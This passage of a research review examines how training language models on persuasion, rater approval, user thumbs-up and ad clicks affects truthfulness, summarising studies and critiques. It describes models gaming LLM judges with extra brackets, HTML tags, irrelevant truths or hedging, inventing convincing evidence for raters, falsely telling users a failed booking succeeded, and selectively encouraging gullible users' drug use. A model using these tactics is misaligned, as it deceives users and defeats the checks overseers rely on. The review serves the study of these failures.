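Abdulhai and colleagues' main result is that PPO reduced belief misalignment by 77.6%, from 0.49 to 0.11. Task reward also fell by about a quarter, from 0.53 to 0.40, which is a sizable loss, although they say the method did not significantly sacrifice task performance.

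The penalty for falsehood doesn't explain that loss, because KTO lost just as much when it optimized task reward alone. Adding the penalty to KTO lowered misalignment from 0.44 to 0.29 and left task reward unchanged. Filtered fine-tuning also reduced misalignment without lowering task reward. We would expect these results if misleading the buyer had not increased task reward.

However, the KTO run on task reward alone did not raise task reward. The Goodhart explanation concerns models that have become more persuasive, and this model had not, so the penalty had no gain from deception to remove. The Old Bailey prosecutors had become much more persuasive, so their experiment is more relevant, despite its mixed penalty.

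The 77.6% reduction is also difficult to interpret because its size depends on where the scale puts zero, though the direction of the change is clear. Before rescaling, scores on the house task mostly ranged from −1 to 0.5, with negative scores meaning the buyer became better informed. If the rescaling to 0–1 was linear over that range, a buyer who learned nothing would score about 0.67. Even the untrained model's 0.49 would then mean that the average buyer ended up closer to the truth, and PPO would have made a fairly informative seller more informative.

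Instructing models to be honest worked less reliably than training. With this instruction, misalignment fell from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT-4o mini but rose from 0.68 to 0.75 for the instruction-tuned Llama model with 70 billion parameters.

### The judge as a new proxy

Penalizing falsehood requires a way to detect it, usually another language model acting as a judge. The judge's verdict is also a measurement, and training can exploit its errors just as it can exploit a reward model's errors about persuasion.

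A judge can be fooled even when it has the right answer. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a judge with 1.5 billion parameters graded solutions to school mathematics problems and had the true answer to each. The grades rose sharply during training, while accuracy on new problems peaked early. The trained model had learned to fool the judge by adding excessive brackets and HTML tags. A KL penalty prevented the worst of this, as did a method that favours weights where small changes matter less. The Old Bailey auditor is a much larger model, so such crude tricks may not work on it.

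A subtler trick is to add true but irrelevant claims, which can raise a model's score without deceiving the judge. Suppose a chatbot makes ten claims about the green belt, two of them false. If it adds ten irrelevant truths, its accuracy rises from 80% to 90%, but both false claims remain. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) found true but irrelevant claims in about two-fifths of the long answers produced by each method that gave them. One of the rewards it examined rose with the number of such claims, even though it included a term for relevance. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025), a model rewarded for factuality alone won only 43.5% of comparisons with the original model. Adding a reward for relevance raised this to 54.4%, with little loss of factual precision.

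A model can also avoid being wrong by claiming less. *Baichuan-M3* (2026), a report on a medical model, warns that strict penalties for hallucination can encourage shorter, overly cautious answers. The model's designers therefore varied the penalty with how well it performed its task. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) addresses models that hedge in image captions to get past a judge. It allows one to three uncertain phrases in a typical caption and reduces the reward for more.

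In both persuasion experiments, a model can reduce its penalty and still mislead. Belief misalignment is averaged over messages, so a seller who takes eight messages to mislead the buyer gets half the penalty of one who does it in four. The Old Bailey auditor counts only specific invented claims and does not count doubtful ones, so a penalized prosecutor could replace an invented witness with a vague remark that everything points to guilt.

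The same auditor supplied the penalty and measured the improvement, so any trick that fooled it in training would also make the results look better. The human check is somewhat reassuring because it included models after 100 steps of penalized training. The students' agreement with the auditor was 91% for the six most common strategies. But they reviewed the auditor's verdicts instead of judging the speeches independently, and they didn't review any speeches from step 200, where the published reductions come from.

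These errors could bias the test in either direction. If penalized models hide falsehoods from the judge, they keep whatever persuasive benefit the falsehoods bring, and the test underestimates how much persuasiveness models lose by being honest. If they hedge every claim to be safe, they lose persuasiveness for reasons unrelated to truth, and the test overestimates that loss. People could tell the two cases apart by checking the speeches against the evidence without seeing the auditor's verdicts.

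## Models trained on ratings, clicks and user feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the most common way to finish training a chatbot, also optimizes for a human reaction. People rate or compare answers, a reward model learns to predict their judgements, and the chatbot learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Raters reward accuracy when they can check an answer, but otherwise they have to judge it by how convincing it is.

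The covariance result applies here too. Suppose half of a model's answers are right, and raters approve a share $a_R$ of the right ones and $a_W$ of the wrong ones. The covariance between approval and correctness is then $(a_R - a_W)/4$. If the raters can't tell right answers from wrong ones, the covariance is zero, and selecting for approval doesn't change accuracy. Accuracy falls only if raters approve wrong answers more often than right ones.

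### Where approval differs from attitude change

Suppose our participant, who fears that building on car parks will lead to building on meadows, can give each reply a thumbs up or thumbs down. The chatbot might earn a thumbs up by telling her she is right. A chatbot rewarded for making her more supportive of building would gain nothing by saying this, because it would not change her attitude. Rewarding approval favours falsehoods that people already believe or would like to believe, while rewarding persuasion favours falsehoods that change their attitudes.

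Results about chatbots trained on approval don't carry over directly to chatbots trained to persuade, because a persuading chatbot has to defend its assigned position even when the facts are against it. A chatbot trained on approval can usually give the right answer, which may well be the easiest one to make convincing. The two kinds of training are most similar when a model picks an answer and argues for it, and the rater then decides whether to believe it.

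### Wrong answers that raters accept

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used this set-up in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long text and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a problem. The raters were 35 people experienced in reading and question-answering, and 10 students who knew Python. They had three minutes to judge an answer, with the text in front of them, or ten minutes to judge a program, which they could run on their own tests. They earned more for correct judgements.

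The researchers trained the question-answering model with two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on general preferences between chatbot replies. For programming, they rewarded passing the benchmark's two easiest tests, because a pilot study had found that raters relied on a few simple tests. The table shows what changed after training. The last column covers only the questions that the model got wrong both before and after.

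| Task and reward | Approval, in points | Raters' error rate | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of similar arguments | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general preferences | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely rose in any of the three. If we treat it as constant, we can work out which answers gained approval, because approving a wrong answer adds a rating error and approving a right one removes an error. In programming, approvals and errors rose by almost the same amount, so nearly all the extra approvals were for wrong programs. In the first row, raters approved about 11 more wrong answers per hundred and about 5 fewer right ones.

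The first row also shows how training on approval could start to reduce accuracy. Half of the answers were right, so the raters' error rate of 58.5% means they approved wrong answers about 17 percentage points more often than right ones. Before training, they approved right answers about 14 points more often. Another round of training on these raters' approval would therefore favour wrong answers. This is a rough calculation from 250 questions, and Wen and colleagues didn't run a second round.

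The question-answering model invented evidence both before and after training. Its early inventions were sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant, and raters found the later ones more convincing. A simple count of fabrications might have missed this change. After training, the programs became harder to read, so raters relied more on their own tests. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the rater wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The original model's program passed 58.3% of them but had an error that was easy to spot.

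Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for correct answers. Those models became more accurate, and the increase in wrong answers that evaluators accepted was much smaller. So how much reinforcement learning increases convincing errors depends on what it rewards. This experiment isn't the test of erosion described earlier, though, because rewarding correctness actively maintains accuracy.

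### A dispute about the missing stories

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll seriously challenge the question-answering results. They examined the code and found that the model rarely received enough of the text to answer the question, and that the reward models received none of it. The texts average about 5,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), and the code cut them to fewer than 500. In the critics' check, GPT-4o judged that 86–88% of the shortened texts didn't contain the answer.

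A model in this position can do little better than guess, so training could hardly lower its accuracy and could only make its guesses more convincing. In the critics' reproduction, the trained models chose the same letter about 98% of the time, regardless of the question.

Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with predicted general human preferences as the reward. They also gave the model and the reward model the full text, switched to a newer Llama model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, although they had not rewarded correctness directly.

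The critics attribute the original result entirely to the missing text, but one of their own experiments contradicts this. When they cut the texts again and kept their other changes, accuracy stayed near chance. Their definition of reward hacking requires accuracy to fall, so by that definition the hacking had already disappeared, and the newer model or the added reasoning must also have mattered. However, a model whose reward rises while its accuracy stays at chance might still be learning to convince people of wrong answers, which is the effect Wen and colleagues measured. The critics didn't repeat the human study.

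They also didn't retrain the programming model. They found that its code cut about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of the programs, which might have encouraged dense, unreadable ones. But they say they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the programming result.

A version of the critique on the forum LessWrong, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, includes a reply from the original researchers. They say that they withheld the text from the reward model to simulate people who don't have time to check a long article, and that cutting long inputs is common in practice. Withholding the text is a reasonable way to simulate a rater who can't check, but that doesn't justify hiding it from the model that has to answer, and the original paper doesn't mention either choice. The question-answering results are therefore weaker evidence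 than the programming result. They are decent evidence about what happens when neither the writer nor the judge knows the answer, but poor evidence about ordinary RLHF.

### Users who can be fooled

The critics don't dispute that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. One of them, Micah Carroll, had co-led an experiment on feedback from users rather than paid raters. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on thumbs up and thumbs down from simulated users. They used repeated rounds of KTO, a method that learns from examples labelled desirable or undesirable.

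In one scenario, a user asks the chatbot to book a ticket, and the booking tool returns an error that the user can't see. Users tended to give negative feedback when the chatbot mentioned the error, so it learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded. Training selected directly for the false statement, since no true statement about the booking would have pleased the user as much.

In a second scenario, which is closer to persuasion, the user is undecided about doing something harmful, such as trying smoking. The researchers set up the simulation so that users who go ahead have a good experience and give better ratings. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, which greatly increased the share of users who went ahead. A fact-check like the one in the UK experiments would miss these omissions.

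In a third scenario, users tell a chatbot therapist about a temptation such as drug use. The researchers made only some users "gameable", meaning that those users rewarded the chatbot for encouraging them. The others rewarded sound advice. A short background described each gameable user as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and each of the others as independent. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage those users and gave appropriate advice to everyone else. It still did so when the backgrounds no longer described the gameable users as gullible.

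It may seem odd that the other 98% didn't outvote them. Suppose encouragement earns +1 from a gameable user and −1 from anyone else. If the chatbot couldn't tell users apart, encouragement would earn −0.96 on average, and training would suppress it. But the chatbot sees the background $x$ before it writes a reply $y$, and the ideal solution from earlier then applies to each background separately:

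$$q(y \mid x) \propto \pi(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x, y)}.$$

The formula doesn't include the number of users with background $x$. Real training could still have favoured the majority, because the same weights serve all users, but it didn't in this experiment.

The same could happen with persuasion if a chatbot has enough information about its users to predict who is likely to catch a false claim. This would be hard to detect from average accuracy. If accuracy fell from 80% to 40% in 2% of conversations and stayed the same in the rest, the average would drop by only 0.8 percentage points.

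Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language mostly failed to detect the harmful models. Filtering the training data was only partly effective. When another model removed conversations it classified as harmful, the booking chatbot stopped lying about the booking but began to discourage users from travelling.

Williams and colleagues used simulated users. They argue that real people probably behave similarly, and they cite Wen and colleagues' human study in support, so the dispute over that study weakens their case somewhat. They also designed some of the simulated users to reward bad behaviour, so the simulation shows that a chatbot can find and exploit a small group of such users, but not how many real users reward a chatbot for misleading them.

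### Losing the truth or not reporting it

A chatbot that tells a customer something false may have lost track of the facts, or it may represent them correctly and assert something else. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, tried to separate the two, starting from Frankfurt's idea of indifference to truth. Their Bullshit Index compares what a model asserts with what it seems to believe:

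$$\text{BI} = 1 - |r(p, y)|.$$

Here $p$ is the probability the model gives to a statement when asked about it in a multiple-choice question, $y$ is 1 if the model asserts the statement to the user and 0 if it denies it, and $r$ is the correlation between $p$ and $y$ across many statements. An index near 0 means that the model's claims depend closely on its beliefs, which is also true of a model that consistently claims the reverse of what it believes. An index near 1 means that claims and beliefs are almost unrelated.

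They applied it to shopping assistants trained for immediate user satisfaction. The user wants a product with a particular feature but can see only the prices. The assistant is either told whether the cheapest product has the feature or given no information about it. The table shows how often a Llama model with 8 billion parameters said the product had the feature.

| What the assistant was told | Before training | After training |
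|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing about the feature | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The index rose by 0.285 (95% confidence interval 0.216 to 0.355). Liang and colleagues conclude that the model had become "uncommitted to reporting" the truth more than it had become confused about it, because its measured beliefs lost less accuracy than its claims did.

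But the index can also rise because a model starts asserting statements it is less confident in. Suppose a model's beliefs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and it asserts every statement it considers more than 50% likely. Its index is about 0.13. If it starts asserting everything it considers more than 10% likely, the index rises to about 0.48, even though its beliefs still determine every claim. A higher index therefore doesn't always mean that a model has become indifferent to the truth.

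The table suggests that after training the assistant said yes far more often and its answers depended less on the facts. Under the signal-detection model used earlier for the Old Bailey recognition test, its claims separated products with the feature from products without it by about 2.3 standard deviations before training and 1.5 after. A lower threshold for saying yes would alone have left that distance unchanged.

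These results favour selection over erosion. The assistant could still give sensible probabilities when asked directly, and shoppers were more satisfied when it told them that the cheapest product had what they wanted. Like the Old Bailey prosecutors, though, it was given the relevant facts, so the result doesn't show whether training damages facts stored in a model's weights.

The middle row shows a different problem, because the assistant had no fact to report or conceal. The only accurate answer was that it didn't know, which it gave 62% of the time before training and 10% afterwards. Shoppers find "it has the feature" more satisfying than "I don't know". A chatbot trained to persuade may invent a survey for much the same reason when it has no real one to cite.

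Training also increased what Liang and colleagues call paltering, the use of true statements to mislead. After training, paltering was associated with a larger loss to the shopper than unverified claims were. The ratings behind this result are fairly subjective, because people agreed only slightly about which replies contained these kinds of bullshit. However, the automated judge matched the majority view in 70–90% of cases.

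### The withdrawn ChatGPT update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic, and began withdrawing it three days after the release was complete. OpenAI first wrote, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". In a longer account on 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it explained that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down. OpenAI believed that this and other changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Both GPT-4o versions in the UK experiments were older than this update.

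Adding a reward signal can make training increase sycophancy even if the existing signal is unchanged. When a reward is a weighted sum of signals, its covariance with sycophancy is the weighted sum of the signals' covariances with sycophancy. Suppose that covariance is −0.2 for the primary signal and +0.3 for user feedback. (OpenAI published no such numbers.) If feedback has 20% of the weight, the reward's covariance is −0.10 and training reduces sycophancy. If feedback has 50%, the covariance is +0.05 and training increases sycophancy.

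User feedback also influenced the decision to release the update. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but its standard evaluations looked good and a small trial suggested that users liked it, so the company went ahead. Such a trial is poorly suited to detecting sycophancy, because a model that has learned to please users tends to do well in it.

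This is the only case here in which a company has publicly linked user feedback to a fault in a widely used chatbot, but it is weak evidence about accuracy. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. The update combined several changes, and neither account reports how much each one contributed. The fault also went beyond false claims, as the updated model validated people's doubts and encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI published no figures on whether the model got more facts wrong.

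### Advertisements trained on clicks

*Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes AdLlama, a Meta model that rewrites advertisers' text for Facebook. Meta trained it on people's clicks instead of their stated preferences. It first trained a reward model on past advertisements that differed only in wording, marking the version with more clicks per view as better. It then used reinforcement learning to train a 7-billion-parameter Llama model to write text that scored well on the reward model.

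Meta tested AdLlama for ten weeks in early 2024 by randomly assigning each of 34,849 US advertisers to use either it or a model trained only to imitate good advertisements.

 

With AdLlama, the share of views that led to a click rose from about 3.1% to 3.3%, a relative increase of 6.7%. The published standard error implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.7% to 13% for that increase, so the gain is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

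Jiang and colleagues describe clicks as a proxy for purchases, which were too rare to train on. The difference matters for accuracy because people click before they have had much chance to check anything. A false claim about a product can lead someone to click but then put them off buying, and the reward model would record only the click.

The paper's main text reports no measure of whether the advertisements were true. Its discussion of limitations covers creativity, tone and the variety of advertisements on the platform, but not truth. The field test shows that training on a behavioural measure can work at commercial scale, but not how it affected the advertisements' accuracy.

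The reward included a penalty for length because the model tended to write advertisements that were too long. Length is easy to measure, so the researchers could notice the drift and correct it. A drift towards false claims would have been harder to notice, since someone would have had to check the claims against the products.

Advertisers provided one safeguard, since they had to choose each variation before it ran and could edit it. They know their products and may have rejected false claims, though they also want clicks. Advertisers with AdLlama created 18.5% more variations, which suggests that they preferred its text but doesn't show why. Meta could test for fabrication fairly easily by giving both models the same original advertisements and counting the factual claims each one adds.
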